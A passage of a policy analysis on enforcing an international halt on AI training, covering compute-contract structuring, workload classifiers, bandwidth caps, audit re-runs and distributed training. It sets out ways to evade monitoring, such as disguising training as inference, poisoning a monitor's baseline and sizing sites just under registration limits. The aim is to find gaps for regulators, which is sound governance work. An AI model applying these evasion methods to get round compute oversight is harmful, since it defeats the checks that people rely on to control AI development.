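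Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further in a television interview, asking whether Nvidia had been selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies". The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), which quotes him, also reports that Megaspeed says its business is lawful and complies with US export controls. Bessent was giving his opinion, and no court has ruled on it.

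Singapore's inquiry comes closest to addressing who controls Megaspeed, which is what a KYC check would need to establish. The government described the company's former chief executive as one of its key controllers. According to HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*, police found insufficient evidence that she had committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Investigations of the company and six other people continue.

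Singapore has also charged a Chinese national with offences including defrauding Supermicro, in a case involving about $390 million. He has not been convicted, and the charges do not name Megaspeed, although the HeadTopics headline *Li Ming Named Key Figure in Megaspeed Nvidia Chip Smuggling Ring* presents a smuggling ring as fact.

Megaspeed was itself a provider, not a tenant hiding from one. If investigators show that it was a front, its checks on its own customers will have been worthless, and the useful check would have been Nvidia's check on Megaspeed. But Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars in sales by looking too closely. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports Senator Maria Cantwell's complaint that the Commerce Department put off restrictions despite repeated warnings. Delay matters because 325 H100s could complete eight runs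 of 10^24 FLOP in two years.

### One training run, a hundred contracts

If checks start at a threshold, some customers will stay below it. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers break a large sum into smaller ones. Banks call this structuring, and it is a crime in itself. A developer could likewise split a large computing purchase into smaller ones.

A company can divide a run of 10^24 FLOP into 100 contracts of 10^22 FLOP each. At 40% utilisation, each contract takes about 7,000 chip-hours, or 37 days on one eight-chip server, and costs about $17,500. The run would still be illegal, because the MIRI draft treats chips working on the same job as one cluster. Dividing it would help the company only if the separate machines could train a model together, which newer training methods have made easier.

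If 100 different customers signed with 100 different providers, each provider would see a small, ordinary order. Each order would use 1% of the computing allowed under the ceiling, far below the 50% that triggers the first warning. An order from a start-up adapting a model for its own business would look much the same. If several of the contracts were with one provider, its fraud controls might detect that the customers shared a payment card or an address.

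Regulators could see more by collecting records from every provider. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes audits that calculate how much computing each customer has used:

Total FLOP = peak speed of a chip × utilisation × seconds in use × number of chips

For one of these contracts, that is 989 trillion × 0.4 × 3.16 million × 8, or about 10^22. The provider may not know the utilisation, but it knows the chip-hours because it bills for them, so it can assume full use and get an upper limit of 2.5 × 10^22. According to the paper, providers would probably also need a shared platform for this information, because a customer could use several of them at once.

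A regulator could not detect the run by adding up the contracts unless it knew they were linked. A large provider with 100,000 H100s could fill about 125,000 contracts of this size a year, so the hundred contracts would be 0.08% of its annual capacity. To link them, the regulator would have to notice that the customers shared an owner or a source of money, or that their machines were exchanging data.

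In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist derive a detection method from what they consider realistic assumptions about cloud providers' capabilities. They report that it efficiently detects the evasion scenarios they analysed. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) objects that the method relies on each provider correctly recognising the work on its own chips, and that the defence "collapses" if customers can disguise training as something else.

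Data traffic is another possible clue, but a weak one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that the machines training the model INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the interval to hide the pattern. According to the paper, detection would be challenging unless providers share information.

Splitting a training run among shell companies also gives the authorities more chances to catch it. If each of 100 contracts independently had a 1% chance of exposure, the chance of at least one being exposed would be 63% (1 − 0.99^100). At 5% each, it would be over 99%. The contracts would not be independent, since a disguise that fooled one provider would probably fool others, and exposing one shell would help only if it led to the rest. Still, a developer that used many fronts would need all of them to stay undetected and everyone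 who ran them to keep the secret.

### Following the money

The total cost stays the same however many contracts there are. The table uses the same rental price and utilisation as before.

| Total training | H100-hours | Rental cost | Contracts of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | 70,000 | $176,000 | 10 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 702,000 | $1.8 million | 100 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 7 million | $18 million | 1,000 |
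| 10^26 FLOP | 70 million | $176 million | 10,000 |

If a developer funds a shell company, the money goes from the developer's accounts to the providers through banks, which keep records of both ends. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) compares detecting this with catching people who split up bank deposits to avoid reporting rules, and proposes auditing organisations suspected of undisclosed purchases. It estimates that the hardware for a distributed run of 10^26 FLOP would cost several billion dollars, and suggests that private companies in market economies could not easily hide spending on that scale.

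The argument is convincing for 10^26 FLOP but much less so for the limits in the MIRI draft. A large AI company could hide $1.8 million among its consultants' fees, and $176,000 would pay for enough training to reach the draft's limit on improving an existing model. Bank records would still exist, but investigators would need a reason to look at them, so the records are better for proving a case that a tip or an inspection has opened than for finding a new one.

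Legislators could make prosecution easier by making structuring an offence, as banking law does. Prosecutors would then have to prove that a company had split its purchases to avoid a check, but would not have to reconstruct the model. Providers might also need legal protection to pool their records, because US antitrust law may restrict what competitors tell each other, as Egan and Heim note. They suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two firms find their shared customers without revealing the others. In a halt, providers could send their records to the regulator instead.

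### Companies that are their own provider

A KYC check assumes that the customer and the provider are different companies. Google and Meta train models in their own data centres, so no outside provider can refuse them. The same is true of a smaller developer that buys its own chips. Some outside providers are also not very independent of their customers. Amazon and Google, for example, rent computing to Anthropic and have invested in it.

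Heim and colleagues argue that companies should not escape the rules by calling their use internal. They would count in-house computing as providing computing power, and have the company keep the same records as any cloud provider. Auditors would then have records to check, but a company that meant to break the halt would be writing those records about itself. Know-your-customer checks also add almost nothing in a place like a Google data centre, where identity is not in doubt, so enforcement against these companies would have to rely mostly on inspections of registered clusters.

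The checks are more useful for limiting access to other companies' chips. A company whose own data centres were under inspection might try to rent chips elsewhere, and the checks would make it harder to do so without giving its name. They have to cover resellers as well, because a provider may know only the broker that rented a thousand chips and not the 50 customers using them.

### Privacy and small customers

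Collecting customers' home addresses and identity numbers creates a store of personal data that somebody could misuse or steal. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) cites a 2024 assessment by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that KYC for cloud providers was incompatible with other rules, including those on privacy. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down, on privacy grounds, a requirement to give the general public access to registers of beneficial owners.

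That judgment still left the registers open to the authorities. European privacy law also allows companies to process personal data when a statute requires it, so a law that clearly imposed the checks would remove much of the conflict. Most of the checks would not require providers to look at customers' data or code. Privacy is a stronger objection to a shared database that every provider could search than to reports that only a regulator reads.

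Small customers would bear more of the burden as the threshold fell. Egan and Heim quote an estimate that banks and other financial institutions spent $274 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. If a full check cost $500, it would add 0.03% to a contract worth $1.75 million but almost 3% to one worth $17,500. The check would also cause delays, which might be a bigger problem for a university laboratory than the fee.

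Egan and Heim expected few customers to fall near the threshold, because most use either very little computing or a great deal. That was reasonable for a threshold at the scale of GPT-4, but many start-ups and universities spend between $17,500 and $1.75 million. They also suggested a tiered system, with a light check for everyone and a full check for large users. Under a halt, the light check could cover identity, ownership and source of payment, which a regulator would need to link a hundred small contracts, without requiring every small customer to explain its research.

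## Training runs disguised as other work or split across sites

A company could report a forbidden training run on its own registered chips as permitted inference, so inspectors need to find out what the chips are doing. A company could also keep chips off the register by spreading them over sites that are each too small to require registration.

### What training does differently

Training and inference both pass data forwards through the model. In training, the chips also work backwards through it to calculate a correction for each parameter, then apply the corrections. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a page of text takes about three times as much computation and energy as reading it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* points out that a developer can spread out the extra energy use or train less, but cannot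 update the model without using extra energy. Training also needs more memory, because the chips have to hold the corrections as well as the parameters.

In a large training run, the chips compute at high power, then exchange corrections at lower power, and repeat this about once a second. Power use during inference is less regular because users' requests arrive at random.

Training differs most from answering users' questions in the traffic between chips. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates this traffic for a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one set of training corrections takes up 1.34 terabytes. If a group of chips sends and receives that much every ten seconds, it moves about 270 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 chips answering users' questions needs to move only about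 1.4 megabytes a second, because copies of a finished model don't need to exchange data with each other.

Duration is a poor clue on its own. A training run can keep chips busy for months, but so can a popular chatbot.

### Classifying work from power and other readings

Workload classification uses these differences to infer what a chip is doing. Researchers published at least four tests of it in 2026, and in each one they also tried to hide training, as an operator might.

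The telemetry study, by Robi Rahman of MIRI and Sabiha Tajdari of the University of Virginia, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, such as power, temperature and memory use. It trained its classifier on about 1,400 runs on nine types of chip. But the operator's software relays these readings, so a dishonest operator could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. An inspector could own such a probe and keep the operator away from it.

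*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe on one H200. Its classifier learned what the declared work looked like, without seeing any training runs, and flagged everything else. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured power at the supply of a whole data centre, but simulated both the centre and its power use.

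| Study | When nobody hid the training | Against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|
| *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* | 98.2% accuracy | Caught 43–87% |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 97% accuracy | Caught 48–88%, or at least 98% with an extra test |
| Kimpson | Flagged at least 99.9% | Flagged at least 99.9% |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Caught at least 96% | Caught 27% of five-minute periods, but 87% of runs within a day |

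The 43% in the first row is for an operator who had studied the inspectors' classifier, which the paper compares to infiltrating the regulator. A disguise missing from the classifier's training data is a more likely problem. Before the classifier was trained on any disguises, it recognised some disguised training only 6% of the time. After training on other disguises, it caught between 59% and 100% of the unfamiliar ones that did not exploit inside knowledge. It did best on training spread over several chips, catching at least 99.6%. That is encouraging because large runs need many chips, but the largest servers tested had only eight.

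Disguising a training run also slows it down. The four disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tried cut training speed by 28% to 69%, which would stretch a 90-day run to between four and ten months. In the data-centre simulation, only one approach, making the training schedule very irregular, hid much from the meter. Its most effective version needed 93% more computing to produce an equally good model. That much extra computing might well deter a company from hiding a billion-dollar run, but it would be less of an obstacle to a run just above the MIRI draft's ceiling, where doubling the computing adds less than $2 million at the rental price used earlier.

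Kimpson's method looks the strongest. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds. But it depends on an honest recording of the declared work, and the operator controls the chips while inspectors make that recording. If the operator slips some training into the recording, the monitor can learn to ignore training and will give no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors could test the monitor with a known training job, but Kimpson found that it could pass this test and still miss hidden training. Inspectors would need to control the software on the chips during the recording, or make the recording on their own chips and hope that the results carried over.

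The method raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate per chip, inspectors of a data centre with 100,000 chips would receive more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. They would have to look for alarms that persisted or appeared on many chips at once, an approach that an experiment on one chip cannot test.

A meter on the main supply would be easier to install, but it can detect only large runs. The simulations covered hidden runs that used at least a fifth of the power going to AI work. A run of 10^24 FLOP on 325 H100s would use about 0.3% of the chips in a 100,000-chip centre, and the meter would almost certainly miss it. Other machinery with a regular cycle can also set off the detector. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) instead calculates an upper limit on the amount of hidden computing, of any kind, that is consistent with a power reading.

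### Limiting the links between chips

Scher and Thiergart favour bandwidth limits that would make large training runs impractical, so inspectors would not have to recognise them. Chips would keep fast links inside each group, but a cap on the links between groups would make them too slow for the corrections exchanged in training. They expect this to need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to a company's code.

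Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by Scher of MIRI, tested the idea on two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Training moved 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the servers, while answering text questions moved about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation moved the most data of any permitted work, peaking at about 700 kilobytes a second, so they proposed a limit of one megabyte a second.

They also tried DiLoCo, a training method designed to need less communication. Each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps, and then the groups average their changes. This cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which broke the limit and set off the alarm. With a hard cap of one megabyte a second, moving those 100 gigabytes would have taken 28 hours.

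Engineers could install the basic software in only a few weeks, but it would run on the company's own machines, so the company could easily fake the results. The company Amodo has built a prototype that enforces a limit with separate hardware. Loading a model onto the chips also breaks the limit, so inspectors would have to allow for that. Better training methods might eventually stay within the limit.

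Training inside a single group is a more immediate problem. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, for example, and companies need dozens of chips working closely together to serve their largest models. The table shows how quickly one group, running at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision, could reach the limits in the MIRI draft without sending anything over the capped links.

| Chips in one group | Time to 10^23 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
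|---|---|---|
| 8 H100s | 1 year | 10 years |
| 16 H100s | 6 months | 5 years |
| 128 H100s | 23 days | 7½ months |
| Nvidia rack of 72 newer GB200 chips | 18 days | 6 months |

A cap on bandwidth could therefore prevent a training run of 10^26 FLOP, but it could prevent one of 10^24 only if the groups were too small to serve the biggest models. The draft's stricter limit on improving existing models would be even harder to enforce, since a single rack could exceed it in under three weeks.

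### Re-running a sample of the work

A company could keep a log of everything its chips did, and inspectors could rerun some of the logged work to check it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes network taps, devices on the cables that record random samples of the data going into and out of each chip. Inspectors would run the program listed in the log on the recorded inputs. If the outputs differed from the recorded ones, the chip had probably been doing something else.

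The inspectors do not need to see users' conversations or the company's model. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that makes a short digital fingerprint of all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. The inspectors keep the fingerprints, while the data goes to a secure group of computers that does the checking. Such a device makes it harder to get the results of hidden training out of the centre, but does not directly prevent the training.

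Random checks can catch a mislabeled training run with few samples. Suppose a company with 100,000 H100s logs a 10^24 FLOP training run as inference, and the run takes 0.08% of the year's chip-hours. If inspectors re-run n chip-hours chosen at random, the chance that they pick at least one false entry is 1 − 0.9992^n, which reaches 95% at about 3,750 chip-hours. One server with eight chips could repeat that much work in three weeks.

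This works only if the log accounts for all of the chips' time, so inspectors would also have to determine how much of each chip's capacity the declared work used. Re-runs of honestly declared work do not always match the original results exactly, because different chips can round numbers slightly differently. Any tolerance for these differences leaves some room to cheat.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, argues that training "would hardly slow at all" under verification that lacks reliable proof of how much computing and memory the declared work uses, frequent wiping of the chips' memory, and very accurate re-running of outputs. With these measures, training would probably slow, at least while developers rely on current algorithms.

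Prototypes of network taps exist, but Scher and Thiergart say a computing centre that rival countries would both trust with their secrets is "a tall order". A government checking only its own companies could do so without such a centre.

### Tamper-resistant hardware

The remaining approach is to build the checks into hardware that the company cannot alter. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor would issue a "receipt" for each piece of work, recording what data went in and how the chip processed it. Other processors would combine the receipts into a statement about the whole job, such as how a particular model was made. The proposal leaves some problems open, including how to stop a company from hiding extra computing in a job, for instance through inputs that it describes as training data.

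Such hardware would make the other methods more reliable. For example, the telemetry classifier would work on a company's own chips only if the company could not falsify the readings, replay old ones or replace the classifier with one that flags fewer workloads.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years, then fit it to existing chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still described the broader design as at an early stage in April 2026. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* adds that two related ideas do not work on today's hardware and cannot be added later without suitable firmware: chips that need a renewable licence, and chips that can exchange data quickly only within a fixed group. A halt that began soon would have to rely on inspectors and external sensors for several years.

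### Reinforcement learning looks like inference

Much post-training now uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe the method as a large amount of inference with a small amount of traditional training, and warn that bandwidth limits may not stop it.

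The split of computation between writing attempts and training on them depends on what share of the attempts the developer uses for training. Training on a piece of text takes about three times as much computation as writing it. If the model learns from every attempt, writing accounts for a quarter of the total (1 ÷ 4). If it learns from one attempt in ten, writing accounts for 77% (10 ÷ 13). Writing's share of chip time is usually higher than its share of computation, because a model writes one word or fragment at a time, which leaves much of the chip's computing power idle.

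A developer can also use some chips to generate text and others to update the model. Most of the chips would then look like part of an ordinary chatbot service, except that they would keep receiving new parameters. This might reveal the training run, since an ordinary service loads a model and leaves it unchanged for a long time.

The four classification studies do not list reinforcement learning among the kinds of training they tested. In both the telemetry study and Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment, training was hardest to detect when small updates were mixed into a large amount of inference. Reinforcement learning has a similar mix even when no one is trying to hide it, so accuracy figures of 97% or 98% may not apply to it. The MIRI draft sets its strictest limit on post-training, where these classifiers are least proven.

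The problem may grow. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that developers are getting more from fine-tuning and from letting finished models compute for longer before they answer, and warns that the distinction between training and inference "may cease to be a reliable governance boundary".

A law that simply permitted inference and banned training would let a company argue that most of a reinforcement-learning run was legal. Legislators could prevent this by counting the computation used to generate training material towards the run's total. Inspectors would still have to find out which outputs the company had used for training.

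A narrower permission to run only registered models with unchanged parameters would be easier to enforce, because inspectors would not have to recognise training. They could re-run a sample of answers on the registered model and investigate any that did not match, although a small update might change only a few answers. Restricting chips to approved models is one of the 28 mechanisms in Scher's catalogue.

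Companies would then have to register every correction to an existing model, even harmless ones. A registered model could also generate training data for a secret model elsewhere, or carry out AI research itself. Scher suggests monitoring what models are asked to do, which would catch some of this but intrude much further into customers' privacy.

### Training across many small sites

None of these checks applies to chips that inspectors don't know about. The MIRI draft exempts clusters of up to 16 H100s because each can do little on its own, but that reason weakens if small clusters can train a model together.

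Low-communication methods such as DiLoCo make it possible to split a training run across sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* says they reduce the traffic between chips by a factor of a thousand or more. An ordinary internet connection can then replace the special cables in a data centre. However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges of data, which wastes some of the computing.

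MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) acknowledged that the draft had not dealt adequately with training split across small sites. Splitting training this way was already illegal, but if inspectors found one small site, its owner could deny that it belonged to a network.

The original definition also measured clusters only by their speed. Fifty Nvidia A100s, an older chip, are slightly slower than 16 H100s, so they did not have to be registered. Yet they have 4,000 gigabytes of memory, compared with 1,280 for the H100s, and memory determines how large a model one site can train. MIRI therefore added a second limit that covers any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory (the fast memory attached to AI chips). This cuts the largest model that an unregistered site can train from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion.

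The April post estimated that the change "nearly doubles" an evader's cost and requires five times as many sites. It summarised a forthcoming report, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, which was published in May. The report repeats the figure for sites but puts the extra cost at about 50% for a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. The post gives no exact model size, so the two cost estimates may describe different cases. The 50% estimate is safer to use because its basis is clear.

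The report's simulator also estimates the cheapest arrangement for runs of different sizes, before the memory limit applies. It assumes connections of 100 megabits a second, 8-bit arithmetic on these chips and up to two years of training.

| Training run | Sites | Chips at each site | Hardware cost | Memory at each site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | 16 H100s | $1.6 million | 1,280 GB |
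| 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (DeepSeek-V3) | 7 | 16 GH200s | $6.3 million | 2,304 GB |
| 10^25 FLOP | 34 | 16 GH200s | $31 million | 2,304 GB |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4,706 | 16 H100s | $3.8 billion | 1,280 GB |

The new limit catches the two arrangements in the middle. It misses the other two because their sites have exactly 1,280 gigabytes each, and the definition covers only clusters with more. The amendment therefore makes a mid-sized run more expensive but leaves open the cheapest way past the draft's ceiling, 32 chips split across two sites.

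MIRI argues that an illegal network would need tens of thousands of sites and that some of the technicians who visited them would reveal them. This is a good argument against a frontier-scale run, even though the later report estimates that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need fewer than 5,000 sites. The argument is weaker for a run of 10^25 FLOP, which would take 34 sites, or perhaps 170 under the memory limit, and weaker still for a network of two sites, which would need hardly any staff.

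The models would also be worse than their total training compute suggests. Each site can hold only a fairly small model, so an evader has to keep training it long after a larger model would have made better use of the chips. By the simulator's estimate, the 10^26 FLOP run would produce a model no better than one from a well-planned run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in one data centre.

Actual runs have been much smaller. The largest that the report found using DiLoCo-type methods is Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet with 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. The model has about 73 billion parameters and matched the quality of Meta's older Llama 2 70B. Its training used almost half of the 10^24 FLOP that the MIRI draft allows for a new model, so a distributed run at that limit would be only a modest step up. A run of 10^26 FLOP would be about 200 times larger than Covenant-72B's. The simulator's estimates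 of lost efficiency come from experiments with no more than 16 copies of a model, and the report says its figures become very uncertain for a run that large.

Research from outside MIRI supports the general point but does not test this kind of evasion. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* surveys the risks but does not estimate how much hidden small sites could achieve. The May report describes an Epoch AI study which found that developers could link 23 large data centres over 4,800 kilometres of fibre, but those centres would together draw 10 gigawatts, too much to hide.

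Governments would struggle to spot the traffic between sites. The report calculates that a run above 10^25 FLOP needs less than 40 megabits a second at each site, while the average American connection can upload 57. Encryption conceals the content, and an evader could make the pattern of traffic look irregular. Limiting connections to 10 megabits a second would raise the cost of hardware for a run of 10^25 FLOP from $31 million to $2.8 billion. Few governments would impose that limit on every household. But Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a cap of about 8 megabits a second, which a registered data centre could accept between its groups of chips with little effect on its customers.

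## Exemptions for research

A company could carry out a training run openly if it got the run classed as permitted research. A halt without exemptions would be easier to police, but it would stop work that most governments want to continue, including some that the halt depends on.

### Why a halt needs exemptions

Safety research has the strongest claim to an exemption. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting the halt is that alignment researchers have spent years solving problems successfully, which they cannot do if the halt bans their experiments. Much of this work, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, needs little model training, but some of it looks just like product development. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and became a main ingredient of ChatGPT. A company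 could truthfully describe the same post-training run as a safety study or a product upgrade.

A company might also say that it has to build a stronger model to study that model's dangers. Anthropic's 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* made a similar argument, that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Regulators who accepted this argument would have to exempt almost any frontier training run.

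Medical work is easier to separate from general AI development if the training data is narrow. The start-up EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10^24 FLOP to train ESM3, a model for designing proteins, so ESM3 would need an exemption from the MIRI draft's ceiling. An inspector could confirm from the data that the model had learned about proteins and not how to write software. A medical chatbot is harder to separate because it can be built from a general language model, as Google did when it adapted PaLM to make Med-PaLM. A company could use a "medical" run of that kind to improve a general model.

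Universities need to teach and run experiments, but a company could pay a university to train a model for it. Companies that serve existing models need to fix security faults, and they could make the models more capable in the same update.

### Free, controlled and prohibited work in the MIRI draft

Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission under the draft. For larger runs, the inspectorate's Director-General can exempt activities he or she considers safe, and either the United States or China can veto the exemption. The draft gives safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. An exempt run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would normally get approval, and one above the 10^24 ceiling could go ahead under supervision.

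A separate article restricts research, whatever the size of the training run. It covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across many sites, and improvements in the design or manufacture of AI chips. An international Research Controls division would class each activity as controlled or prohibited. States would monitor controlled research and let the division review it, and would have to stop prohibited research. Work on a specific application, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not advance general abilities.

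A run can therefore be free of oversight even when it is part of a crime. If a company tests a prohibited training method with 10^21 FLOP, the draft bans the research but gives inspectors no routine reason to look at the run. Sixteen H100s could complete about 200 such experiments a year at 40% utilisation.

The draft's definitions also don't specify whether successive runs on the same model count together. A company could put an existing model through eleven unrestricted runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each and exceed the 10^23 limit on post-training in total. Inspectors would no doubt treat these as a single run, but the agreement should make that explicit.

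A company could not evade the draft by paying a university to do prohibited research, because the draft forbids states to assist such research by funding, hosting, supervising or publishing it. The drafters say this holds each state responsible for its part in a project that spans several countries. The Director-General could also change which research is restricted immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

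### Exemptions in existing AI law

The EU AI Act's *Article 2* contains two research exemptions. The first covers AI that a developer builds and puts to use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", so a company that also sold the model would lose the exemption. But the act does not define scientific research or require developers to apply for the exemption.

The second exemption is much wider and covers "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, except testing in real-world conditions. The preamble to the EU AI Act justifies the exemptions on the grounds of freedom of science and extends the second to research aimed at a product. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, reads the second exemption as covering pre-training and post-training until the company deploys the model publicly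 or internally. It thinks the legal position of general-purpose models that a company uses only internally remains uncertain. The exemption may also be incomplete, because another article requires developers to notify the European Commission once they know that a model will exceed 10^25 FLOP, which may be before training ends.

This exemption makes sense in a law about products, but it would defeat a halt. A company that kept its model secret would never put it on the market, so the training would stay exempt as long as the company also didn't use the model internally.

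New York's RAISE Act requires frontier developers to be open about safety and applies to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the act exempts "accredited colleges and universities engaged in academic research", along with Empire AI, a computing consortium of New York universities. California's SB 53 uses the same computing threshold but has no comparable exemption for universities.

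An exemption based on who trains the model is easy to check, but companies could exploit it by working through a university. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025, which has since been replaced, partly dealt with this by treating a company that acquired all the rights to a model as its developer. A halt would need to stop the training itself, because the model would already exist by the time the rights changed hands.

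| Exemption | What qualifies | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft, small runs | Any run below 10^22 FLOP | The developer, without notice |
| MIRI draft, larger runs | Activities considered safe, such as medical technology | The international inspectorate, before the run |
| EU AI Act, scientific research | AI used only for research | The developer, unless a regulator or court later disagrees |
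| EU AI Act, development | Work before release or use | The developer, unless a regulator or court later disagrees |
| New York RAISE Act | Universities doing academic research, and Empire AI | The university, unless the state later disagrees |

The remote access rule's exception for recommender systems also depends on what the customer says the computing is for, but the supplier must at least report the customer's name. A halt that let companies decide for themselves whether they qualified for an exemption would have to rely on penalties after violations had occurred.

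### What small experiments can discover

An exemption for small runs could let companies continue useful research, because much of it doesn't need large clusters. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors. Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI draft, estimated the computing used for the experiments in the paper that introduced each one. About half of the innovations would have been possible on no more than eight H100s, or with no more computing than it took to train GPT-2, a 2019 model.

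The table gives some of his examples, with the hardware converted into H100-equivalents and the computing compared with the draft's free limit.

| Innovation | Purpose | Total FLOP | H100-equivalents | Share of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 | 0.09% |
| Transformer | Network design behind most language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 | 0.4% |
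| RMSNorm | Keeps training stable | 1.4 × 10^20 | 0.15 | 1.4% |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central calculation | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2.6 | 6% |
| ZeRO | Spreads training over many chips | Negligible | 51 | Negligible |

ZeRO would have needed a registered cluster despite using very little computing. A single H100 could run the experiments behind the transformer, the most important of these innovations, in little more than a day.

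Barnett's figures omit failed experiments, later work confirming that an idea holds up in large models, post-training, and the unpublished methods of companies such as OpenAI. The computing used for new innovations has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. But the researchers behind these innovations had plenty of chips, and Barnett expects that people with fewer would run smaller experiments and look for ideas suited to that scale. He concludes that limits on computing would not slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless governments combined them with other measures, such as legal restrictions.

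Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a reason to expect less from small experiments. They trained small models with and without particular innovations and measured how much computing each version needed to reach the same standard of performance. Most of the innovations cut the computing by less than half. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older network design, grew with scale, from about 8-fold at a low standard to 29-fold at a higher one. They estimated that an early transformer's advantage would reach about 350-fold by extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023.

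They estimate that the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its data account for 88% of the efficiency gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. Researchers limited to small runs might overlook such an innovation, or even reject it because it did worse at first. However, the largest transformer in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for large models are extrapolations.

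The finding is only modestly reassuring about the draft's limits. A budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is barely above the limit for runs that need no permission, so a company could have seen most of the transformer's advantage without asking. Gundlach's result matters more for innovations whose benefits appear only at 10^25 FLOP or above. A company could collect promising ideas in small experiments, but it would need a large run to find out which worked.

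The draft would have inspectors review the code of any run above 10^22 FLOP for methods that are not on the approved list. Scher expects a group with a small secret cluster to want monitored chips for its larger training runs, so this check could stop it from using what it had discovered. A company could still keep an idea until the halt ended or use it on chips that inspectors had not found.

### Whaling under scientific permits

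The ban on commercial whaling shows how much activity can continue under a research exemption. The International Whaling Commission voted for the ban in 1982, and it took effect from the 1985–86 season. But Article VIII of the 1946 whaling convention lets a government give its nationals permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", subject to whatever conditions that government "thinks fit". The article also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable, so they can sell the meat.

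Japan began whaling in the Antarctic under such permits in the 1987–88 season, as its commercial whaling was ending. Its first programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. The second, JARPA II, began in 2005 with a yearly target of about 850 minke whales, roughly twice the previous quota, plus 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. Governments had to submit their plans to the commission's Scientific Committee, which could criticise a permit but not block it.

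Australia took Japan to the International Court of Justice over its JARPA II whaling programme in 2010 and won by 12 votes to 4 in March 2014. The court declined to define scientific research but accepted that JARPA II could broadly be described as research. It also held that selling the meat did not in itself make the permits unlawful. The court decided the case by asking whether the use of killing in the programme's design and implementation was "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives", which it judged objectively, without relying on the Japanese government's view.

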